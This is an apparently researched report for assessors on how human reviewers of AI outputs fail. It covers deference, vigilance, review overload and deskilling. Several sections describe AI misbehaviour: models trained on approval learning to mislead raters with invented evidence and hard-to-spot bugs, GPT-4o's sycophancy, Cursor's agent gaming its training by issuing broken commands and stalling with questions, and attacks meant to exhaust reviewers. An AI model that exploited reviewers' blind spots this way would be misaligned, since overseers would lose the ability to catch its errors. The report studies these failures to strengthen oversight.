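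When the proposed grade was too harsh, the teachers' own grades were off by an average of 1.4 points if they thought the proposal came from a colleague and 1.6 if they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, the AI label increased the average error by 22%. When the proposed grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference. Teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology seemed to defer more to the harsh AI grade, though these differences are uncertain.

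The "AI-generated" label explains only a small part of the problem. Teachers who thought a colleague had set the harsh grade were still off by almost half of the three-point error, even though the information needed to correct it was on the same screen. Roy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Gaube and others in which clinicians did worse when given inaccurate advice, whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Removing the label is therefore unlikely to make someone independent of the answer they have read.

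### A heart-sound AI that stopped working

In most of these experiments, the system gave wrong answers at a steady rate. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when an accurate system starts to fail. They asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. All of them read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

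The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The AI gave the right answer for 90% of the first block, 60% of the second, 50% of the third and none of the fourth. In the last block, the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording than the sound, as a further clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so the participants' conditional miss rate there was 42%. Half the participants had to answer before seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of those first answers did not decline, so the recordings had not become noticeably harder. People were now abandoning correct answers after seeing the AI's.

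Few participants realised that the AI had deteriorated. Only 12.5% mentioned it without a prompt, and 37.5% said they had noticed when asked directly about changes. Their trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, even though it had just been wrong ten times in a row.

The trial was small and artificial. Participants had no patient to examine, and a real malfunction might be slower or more erratic. The blocks always came in the same order, so fatigue could have affected the results. The mismatched pictures make it impossible to tell how much of the last block's result came from the AI's answers alone.

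In the first block, participants also scored lower with the AI's help (81%) than the AI would have scored alone (90%), so they must have overruled some of its correct answers. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians, too, often dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions. A reviewer can trust the system too much on some cases and too little on others, and average accuracy won't reveal either problem.

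Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) had earlier found a similar loss in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, which pooled 106 experiments. People working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to lose accuracy when the AI was the better of the two and to gain accuracy when the person was. The first block of the heart-sound trial fits this pattern, but the later blocks do not. In those blocks, the participants were better than the AI, but they would have had to know this to benefit from it, and they were less accurate with its help than without it.

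### Deciding before seeing the answer

The usual remedy is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the system's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing technique because it makes people think the case through. It should help because reviewers search the whole image or document without knowing where the system found something, and they have their own judgement to compare with its answer.

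Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on an AI more than explaining the AI's answers did, although people liked the most effective designs least. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites this result as a reason to try a similar remedy on AI models that use other software. In the West Point experiment, few cadets gave up a correct answer, but everyone answered first, so the experiment can't show whether answering first helped.

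The heart-sound trial showed no sign that deciding first helped. In the last block, participants who had answered first were right 52% of the time, about what guessing would achieve, while those who saw the AI's answer first were right 65% of the time. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the 12.5-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points, so deciding first may not have made people worse.

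Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants came to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI, perhaps because they had read that the AI was 96% accurate and took each disagreement as evidence of their own mistake. Among those who answered first, confidence in their first answers fell over the blocks, although those answers were no less accurate.

A simple calculation shows that this would have been a reasonable conclusion. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, an AI is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree about whether a heart sounds normal, the relative chances are:

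AI right and physician wrong: 0.96 × 0.20 = 19.2%

Physician right and AI wrong: 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2%

The AI is right six times as often, so the physician should usually accept its answer. If the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50%, the same calculation gives 10% and 40%, and the physician should usually keep their own answer. Deciding first gave participants an independent answer, but they also needed to know the AI's current accuracy, and the figure they had was out of date by the second block.

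For an assessor, the main benefit of recording the first answer may be that it allows a measurement. Let m be the share of the system's errors on which the reviewer's first answer is also wrong, and let f be the share of correct first answers that the reviewer abandons after seeing the system's wrong one. If wrong first answers stay wrong, then

conditional miss rate = m + (1 − m) × f

A reviewer who is at first wrong on 20% of the system's errors and then abandons a quarter of their correct answers has a conditional miss rate of 40%. This is the THERP formula again, with f as the degree of dependence, so the conditional miss rate cannot fall below f.

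Deciding before seeing the system's answer can lower m, because the reviewer looks at the case without that answer in mind. It can't remove the part of m that comes from cases that are hard for both the reviewer and the system. It also does nothing by itself to lower f, which depends on what the reviewer believes about the system and what happens when the two disagree.

The reviewer has to commit to the decision that will be acted on. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiology residents categorised breast images and chose what to do next, with risk estimates from a language model. When the estimate was wrong, residents who had correctly categorised the image changed the patient's management to follow the estimate in 19.4% of cases. They chose the right management despite a wrong category in 4.3%. Recording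 the category alone would therefore have made the residents look less influenced by the estimates than they were. This was one simulation with trainees, so the percentages may not apply to experienced physicians.

Strigini and colleagues doubted that mammogram readers would look at the images unaided first just because the procedure told them to. The software should therefore withhold the system's answer until the reviewer has entered their own.

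For some tasks, it isn't practical for the reviewer to write a full answer before seeing the system's. If a programmer had to write a whole code change before reviewing an AI agent's version, there would be no point in using the agent. The programmer could still list beforehand which files the change should affect and which tests it should pass, then compare the agent's work with that list.

An organisation could bring f down to zero by making every first answer final, but the reviewer would then lose the system's help on cases where the system was right. Treating a disagreement as a reason to get more evidence would be better. In the heart-sound example, the physician could order an ultrasound scan of the heart, whose result doesn't depend on the AI's reputation or the physician's confidence.

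## Checking whether the system was trained to win the reviewer's approval

A reviewer who has good evidence and resists the system's influence can still miss many of its errors if the developer trained the system on human approval. That training tends to remove the errors people notice and leave the rest.

The usual method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score the model's outputs or choose the better of two. Asking people about every output would cost too much, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgements. The developer then adjusts the main model to produce outputs with high predicted scores more often.

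When raters notice an error, they give the output a low score, and training makes that kind of error rarer. When they miss an error, the output scores as well as a correct one, so training doesn't discourage it. The remaining errors are increasingly ones that raters miss, and a reviewer with similar knowledge and time will probably miss them too. Dung and Mai point out that RLHF assumes raters can recognise good performance. A safety argument that counts both RLHF and human review as protections relies on this assumption for both.

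This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. A model that did aim to mislead its reviewers would be a further danger, because it could look for their blind spots.

### A safer system with a weaker reviewer

Suppose a system makes 100 errors, 90 easy to see and 10 hard to see. The reviewer misses 5% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. Training on human ratings then cuts the easy errors to 9 but leaves all 10 hard ones.

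| Errors | Number before | Missed before | Number after | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to see | 90 | 4.5 | 9 | 0.45 |
| Hard to see | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 10.5 | 19 | 6.45 |

The reviewer missed 10.5% of the errors before the system was trained and misses 34% afterwards, despite being no less careful. An assessor who applied the old rate to the 19 remaining errors would expect the reviewer to miss about 2, but the true number is about 6.5.

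Fewer errors get through, so the change is an improvement overall. But the reviewer now cuts errors by a factor of three, down from nearly ten. A measured miss rate therefore stops being valid when the model changes, even if the new model is better.

The example assumes that the number of hard errors stays the same, but training can increase it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia analyse an idealised form of RLHF in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). For each prompt, training changes the chance of every possible answer as follows:

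new chance = old chance × e^(β × reward) / average of e^(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of the training, and the average is over the model's original answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 50% of the time, makes an obvious error 30% of the time and makes a hidden error 20% of the time. Raters can't tell the hidden error from the correct answer, so both get the same reward, and training gives both ten times the weight of the obvious error. After training, the model answers correctly 68% of the time, makes the obvious error 4% of the time and makes the hidden error 27% of the time.

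The total error rate has fallen from 50% to about 32%, but hidden errors have become more common. For that to happen, they only needed to score higher than the average answer, not higher than the correct one. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that a type of answer becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with the weight e^(β × reward).

Even a small shift of this kind can cancel the benefit of training. If 7 of the 81 easy errors in the first example had turned into hard ones instead of disappearing, about 10.7 errors would get through, slightly more than before training.

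### Wrong answers that became more convincing

The best-known experiment on this problem used small models that are now far out of date. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then hired people to judge the outputs. For the reading task, 35 evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

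Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's judgements of arguments on the same task, and the other imitated general preferences between chatbot answers. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the evaluators, who mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

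| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific judgements | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These are conditional miss rates, covering only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The increase in these rates therefore can't be due to easier questions dropping out; the wrong outputs had become harder to reject. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed.

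The evaluators' comments suggest how training made wrong outputs harder to catch. After training, the reading model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence, including statistics. The programming model made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Its faulty programs were also harder to read, and some passed every one of an evaluator's three to five tests, whereas faulty programs from before training typically failed the first. The evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs as on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

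A later check of the code casts doubt on how far these figures apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the reading questions were unanswerable during training. The reward models weren't given the passages. The model could therefore earn reward for convincing answers, though it had little chance to earn it by answering correctly.

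Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults for the version trained on general preferences and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the earlier pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell disappeared. When they put the missing-text faults back but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, but the pattern did not return. The original result may therefore also have depended on the older model or its prompts. The researchers did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the other two versions.

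Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They said that many developers cut long texts during training, and that their own team had deliberately withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate raters with no time to check a long article.

Both results are consistent with a model learning to be right when the reward can distinguish right from wrong, and to be convincing when it can't. An assessor should find out what the raters could check, rather than assume that a well-run training process raises the miss rate by about 20 points.

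### Flattery from users' ratings

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising a system for approval can reward it for misleading people. They say this has already happened in commercial products, through feedback from users rather than paid raters. Users rate answers to their own questions, often without knowing whether those answers are right.

In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. The company thinks that several changes combined to cause the problem and that these ratings probably amplified it.

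The update had passed a trial in which a small number of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. The trial was a poor second check on the training because both measured whether users liked the answers. The experts who noticed a problem were judging something else.

The developers of another production chatbot decided not to train directly on such ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Users also often rate the final answer rather than a clarifying question that came before it, which favours long answers over useful questions. The developers now use predicted ratings only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

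Ratings are also misleading when people give them before they know the outcome. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping assistant, one on ratings customers gave straight after the conversation and the other on ratings they gave after they had learned more about how the purchase turned out. An AI played the customers during training, but 200 people took part in the final test.

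| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People couldn't tell the better assistant from the worse one until they saw whether the product met their needs. A reviewer who approves advice before seeing its outcome has the same problem. A developer who collects ratings only after the outcome is known therefore removes one source of error shared by the system and the reviewer.

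A more knowledgeable model wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how closely a model's claims matched the facts it had seen, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). Training for immediate user satisfaction lowered the figure from 0.575 to 0.269, even though the model had not become much more confused about the facts.

### Where the effect did not appear

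Training on preferences can also make a model more truthful. Shapira and colleagues took questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply, and used public reward models to score answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected them. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

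Optimising a model for persuasion does not always make it more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 people read texts on ten political issues. Training a model to imitate persuasive arguments increased its texts' effect on attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training it to favour whichever of two arguments had changed more minds added only 0.03, which could easily be due to chance.

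That null result comes from one small model, and political attitudes are not errors that a reviewer could catch. Dalmiere and colleagues also describe a much larger study, with 76,977 participants and 19 models, which found that post-training and prompting increased political persuasiveness far more than model size did.

Models can mislead people without being trained to. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer tricky questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with a language model. The researchers only told the model which answer to argue for. When people got no feedback on the correct answers, a model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation,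 they came to trust the model that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time.

Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, and conversations persuaded people much more than a bare statement of the answer. Letting reviewers question the system may therefore expose them to more persuasion without giving any new evidence. The questions were hard enough that people in a preliminary test did about as well as if they had guessed, so an expert might resist persuasion better. Arguing for the truth gave the model an advantage only when people had been very confident in their first answer.

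### Rewards from tests and proofs

Developers can avoid some of these problems by rewarding correctness directly. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the reading model only for right answers and the programming model only for passing every test, both became more accurate. Wrong approvals rose much less than under the original rewards. The reading model's explanations were generally unconvincing, so evaluators chose "unsure" more often.

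A test is a good substitute for human approval only if it covers more than the reviewer would check. Wen and colleagues' original programming reward also used tests, but only the two simplest, and the resulting programs fooled people who wrote simple tests of their own. In one example, a program from the trained model passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while a program from before training failed the evaluator's tests but passed 58.3% of the full set.

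Training a system to pass tests removes the errors that the tests detect but leaves the others. A reviewer adds no protection against those remaining errors by approving code because the same tests pass, but may add a lot by checking something the tests don't cover, such as whether the program should have access to customer records. When a computer has checked a mathematical proof, the reviewer's time is better spent on whether the theorem is the one its users need than on the individual steps.

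### Three questions for the developer

The assessor should ask whether the training signal came from people like the reviewer. The developer should be able to describe the raters' expertise, how long they spent on each output and what they could look up. A pharmacist with a patient's records misses different mistakes than a member of the public who spent a minute rating each medical answer. The assessor should also ask whether people rated replies to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes flattery worse, because people whose questions contain a mistaken belief will prefer answers that repeat it, but they have not tested this.

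The check should also cover the system in use, because outputs can be selected for acceptance after the main training has finished. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the software company Cursor trains its coding agent on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor has also trained its code-completion tool to aim for a particular acceptance rate. Even if a model never changes, the product can select for approval by generating several answers and showing the one with the highest predicted approval.

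Cursor's agent learned two ways to avoid bad scores. It issued broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, because the training process discarded those examples, and it put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The company found and corrected both problems. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed with real users, who are trying to get work done and will object. Their argument applies to faults users notice quickly, but most of the feedback arrives within an hour, too soon to reflect a security hole discovered months later. With a new release every five hours, a week spent measuring a reviewer's miss rate could span more than 30 versions of the agent, so the assessor needs either a fixed version or a plan for retesting.

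The assessor can ask the developer which errors the raters could not see. The answer should include errors that were beyond the raters' expertise, errors whose harm appeared only later, and errors they could have found only with evidence they lacked, such as records they couldn't open. For example, raters who saw only an AI system's messages could not have penalised a false report that a supplier had confirmed its new bank details. The assessor can then compare these errors with the ones that the safety argument relies on the reviewer to catch. If the developer doesn't know what the raters could see, the assessor has no basis for applying a miss rate measured on another system's errors.

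## Checking attention, workload and skill over time

A reviewer who passes all the earlier checks on the first day can still be a poor barrier a year later. Errors may become so rare that the reviewer stops looking hard for them, or work may arrive faster than anyone can read it. The reviewer may also lose the skill to recognise errors after leaving the underlying task to the system for a long time. Each of these raises the conditional miss rate, even when the reviewer's evidence and job description stay the same.

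### Errors too rare to look for

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and respond whenever it made a double step. They missed about one in six double steps in the first half hour and about one in four over the rest of the two-hour watch.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, however long they have been searching. Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues reported in 2005 that people looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. In 2013 Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe showed the same effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal screening workload, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists read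 the same 100 cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%.

The usual explanation is that people adjust to how often they find problems. When problems are rare, they stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. A reviewer who does well on a test in which half the outputs are wrong may therefore do much worse at work, where one in a thousand is wrong.

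In Anthropic's experiment, testers had to find one dangerous command among the permission prompts in each session. Anthropic reports that they blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may come from differences between testers, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. But testers let about 83% through even early in a session, so fatigue explains only a small part of their failure.

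A more accurate system makes errors rarer, so it should also make its own reviewer worse. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives this effect for a reviewer who never gets tired or bored. In the model, finding an error takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of missing it after V minutes of checking is e^(−V/κ). An error costs R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and c minutes to deal with later if not. If the system errs on a share q of its outputs, the reviewer who wants to minimise the total time spent should check each one for

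V = κ × ln(q / t), where t = κ / (c − R)

If q is below the threshold t, checking isn't worth the time. Above it, putting this V into the formula for a miss gives a conditional miss rate of t / q, which rises as the system improves. Lijo's example uses 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to repair it and 600 to deal with one that got through, so t is about 0.85%:

| System's error rate | Minutes of checking | Conditional miss rate | Outputs with an uncaught error |
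|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 | 8.5% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 42% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 85% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 100% | 0.5% |

In the model, lowering the system's error rate from 10% to 1% makes the work faster but does not reduce uncaught errors. A safety argument that assumed the miss rate stayed at 8.5% would predict only a tenth as many uncaught errors as the model does.

The rate of uncaught errors in this range depends on how hard errors are to find and how much harm the reviewer thinks a missed one would do. Reviewers may consider only the harm to themselves or their employer, so if a mistake mainly hurts a patient or a customer, they may check far less than they should. They can also misjudge how often the system errs. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who believes it errs a tenth as often as it does will save about 12 minutes per task, but have a net loss of about 34 minutes once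 the extra errors are counted.

Lijo tested the model only on AI reviewers. When told that the AI drafting a financial brief made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the AI reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when it knew the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People may behave differently, and the exact cancellation in the table depends on the assumed shape of the search. But the effect is in the same direction as in the mammogram results.

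An assessor can't tell from the approval rate whether this is happening, because the rate rises both when the system improves and when the reviewer stops reading. Mitchell and colleagues suggest also looking at review time. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or if complex actions get no more time than simple ones, the reviewer's attention is probably slipping. Another sign is that the reviewer no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise. Shorter reviews can also come from practice, so the assessor needs to check by comparing how many known errors the reviewer catches early and late in a shift.

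### More requests than anyone can read

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they are approving. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people using an AI agent are trying to finish their own work, but must also act as safety inspectors each time a prompt interrupts them. To inspect properly, they have to remember the agent's plan, what it has already done and what its next action could damage, and current interfaces give them little help with this.

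Many users respond by turning off some or all of the prompts, so the 97% approval rate covers only the requests that users still see. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. 62% had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for this type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A safety argument that assumes a person approves each command does not hold for those sessions.

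Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, said in June 2026 that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well but that "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (The Next Web, *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*). He compared them to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but to fewer after weeks of false ones. This process is called normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes normal.

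Brandwine gave no measurements of reviewers to support the comparison. Hembree (2026) notes in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon also has a commercial interest in the claim, because it sells agent services that customers can expand faster without human checkpoints. The claim could still be right, and Anthropic's data suggest it is, though Anthropic was also promoting an automated alternative.

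Amazon's alternative is "accountability end to end", in which whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for what it does. This may make people more careful about deploying agents, but it doesn't stop a deployed agent from deleting a database. To prevent that, Amazon limits what each agent is permitted to do.

Attackers can also cause fatigue deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. A miss rate measured under ordinary conditions would not apply during such an attack.

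Approvals from tired reviewers may do further damage if developers train agents on them. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a loop in which reviewers approve plans that are easy to skim, and training then makes the agent's plans smoother and more simplified, which leaves reviewers even less to question. They do not show that this has happened.

### Working out how much a reviewer can check

An assessor can often detect overload before collecting any data on errors:

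share the reviewer can check = minutes available / (items × minutes per real check)

Suppose a programmer receives 60 changes a day from AI agents and needs 12 minutes to check each one properly. Checking them all would take 12 hours. The programmer has three hours a day for reviews, which is enough for a quarter of the changes.

If the programmer misses 10% of errors in a full check, the conditional miss rate over all 60 changes depends on how they spend the three hours:

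| How the programmer spends the time | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|
| Full check of 15 changes picked at random, the rest approved unread | 77.5% |
| Three minutes on each change | 56% |
| Full check of the 15 riskiest changes, if those contain 80% of the errors | 28% |

The 56% miss rate assumes that the chance of a miss falls with time as in Lijo's model. The real rate could easily be higher, since a reviewer may need the first three minutes to understand what a change is for. Picking the riskiest changes to review works best here, but only if someone can identify them. To get a 10% miss rate across all changes, the team would need four such reviewers or a quarter as many changes.

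The assessor should get the 12-minute figure by timing people as they do checks that are thorough enough to find errors. If the assessor uses the average time reviewers currently spend, the calculation will always show that reviewers have enough time.

A team's claimed speed-up can also help show whether it reviews outputs properly. Lijo points out that if people review every output, the job takes at least as long as instructing the system, waiting for it and reviewing the result. Based on figures from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, review time alone limits the speed-up from GPT-5 to 3.6 times, however good its outputs are. If a team says it reviews everything and works ten times faster, either its outputs are unusually easy to check or it isn't checking them properly.

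### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence against alarm about review volume comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output with AI. The average number of code changes per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The share of reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier one, did not rise.

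Over the same period, the company's total number of changes tripled while its number of human reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many changes to handle. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. If reading time is proportional to median size, each reviewer's workload may have risen to about three and a half times its earlier level.

| Share of code changes | Before | By the end |
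|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers had probably reached the limit of their attention, since their comments did not increase with the number of changes they reviewed, although a reviewer can also read a good change carefully and approve it without comment.

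The steady revert rate doesn't show that reviewers remained effective. A team reverts a change only if someone notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo it instead of writing a fix. Roughly speaking,

share reverted = share with an error × share that review misses × share that someone later notices and undoes

The company's data show only that this product stayed about the same. The AI tools may have made fewer errors while people missed a larger share of them, or automated review may have caught what people no longer did. More errors may also have got through that nobody had found yet. Reverts are a reasonable measure of faults that break something quickly and visibly, but a poor measure of security holes, code that will be hard to maintain, and faults that developers repair with a further change.

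He and colleagues also looked for such repairs and found that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change, though they could not check whether a fix concerned the same code. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that slower damage is possible. Even at a constant revert rate, more output means more reverts in total, and the number of reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times.

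Still, the result is a reason to doubt that human code review catches many serious errors. If reviewers had been stopping many changes that would have failed visibly, reverts should have risen when people reviewed far fewer changes, unless the automated reviewers caught the bad ones instead. The company's record may support a claim about its whole process, but it doesn't show how much the human reviewers contributed.

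Human review has also declined in some open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code repositories for AI research, where the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. Throughout that period, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use. For the heavily automated contributors that the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%. Changes with signs of AI use got less review than others overall, but the gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight. How a contributor works therefore seems to matter more for review than whether AI wrote a particular change.

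### Skill that fades without practice

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a task takes away the practice that keeps its operators skilled. Yet they must take over when the automation fails, which is when the work is hardest.

The most cited evidence that this happens with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

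The 19 endoscopists were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the tool arrived and in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) afterwards. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

These percentages are not miss rates, because many patients have no adenoma to find. But if adenomas were equally common in both periods, the endoscopists found adenomas in about a fifth fewer of the patients who had them. An endoscopist who had missed 20% of those patients in the first period would miss about 37% in the second.

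The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so other changes could explain the drop. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. It was also unclear how the study selected its patients. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference should have raised the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, which suggests that any decline in detection mainly affected less dangerous growths.

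A later trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with a similar tool. They counted the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Endoscopists | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
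|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The tool helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that neither group was clearly better or worse after using the tool than before. However, the margin of error for the experienced group allows for a fall to about 23%, and some of the inexperienced endoscopists did very few examinations in the last phase.

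The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the Polish endoscopists were still using the tool on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and fade some time after the tool is withdrawn. One possible cause is a change in how people look at the screen, since in an earlier experiment their eyes moved less when the software was marking polyps. If so, the Polish result reflects a change in habit more than a loss of skill. It would still concern an assessor, because a reviewer is supposed to catch errors while the system is in daily use, which is closer to the situation in Poland.

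Other studies are more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which unaided detection did not decline after a tool was introduced. Endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving, while the weaker ones stayed about the same. Pedersen and colleagues caution that people also learn over three years for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, but there were only six of them.

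All of this concerns one visual task. Reviewing code or legal documents requires people to understand how something works, and that understanding may not last as well as the ability to spot a polyp. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that newcomers may never learn a task well enough to judge an agent's work on it. An organisation could then keep the same number of reviewers while fewer of them each year have ever done the job themselves.

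A decline in reviewers' unaided performance on cases of similar difficulty indicates lost skill. Detecting it requires a baseline, ideally measured before the system is introduced. If the system is already in use, the assessor can compare its reviewers with people who still do the task by hand, though the groups may differ in other ways.

### Which remedies have evidence

The best-supported remedy is to ask reviewers for fewer and more consequential decisions. Suppose a filter sends a person only a few risky commands per session, but lets 40% of the dangerous ones run unseen. If people block 17% of the dangerous commands they see, as Anthropic's testers did early on, they will stop about 10% of all dangerous commands. That is twice the share the testers stopped after 50 prompts, when they saw every command. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports the same remedy more generally. It models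 a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that the safest policy in the model is to send the reviewer only some of the actions.

Neither result comes from an experiment that varied the number of requests each person received. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users had chosen their own mode, and people who approve manually may be doing riskier work. Claude Code users also reject plans far more often than single commands, though they may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because they found an error.

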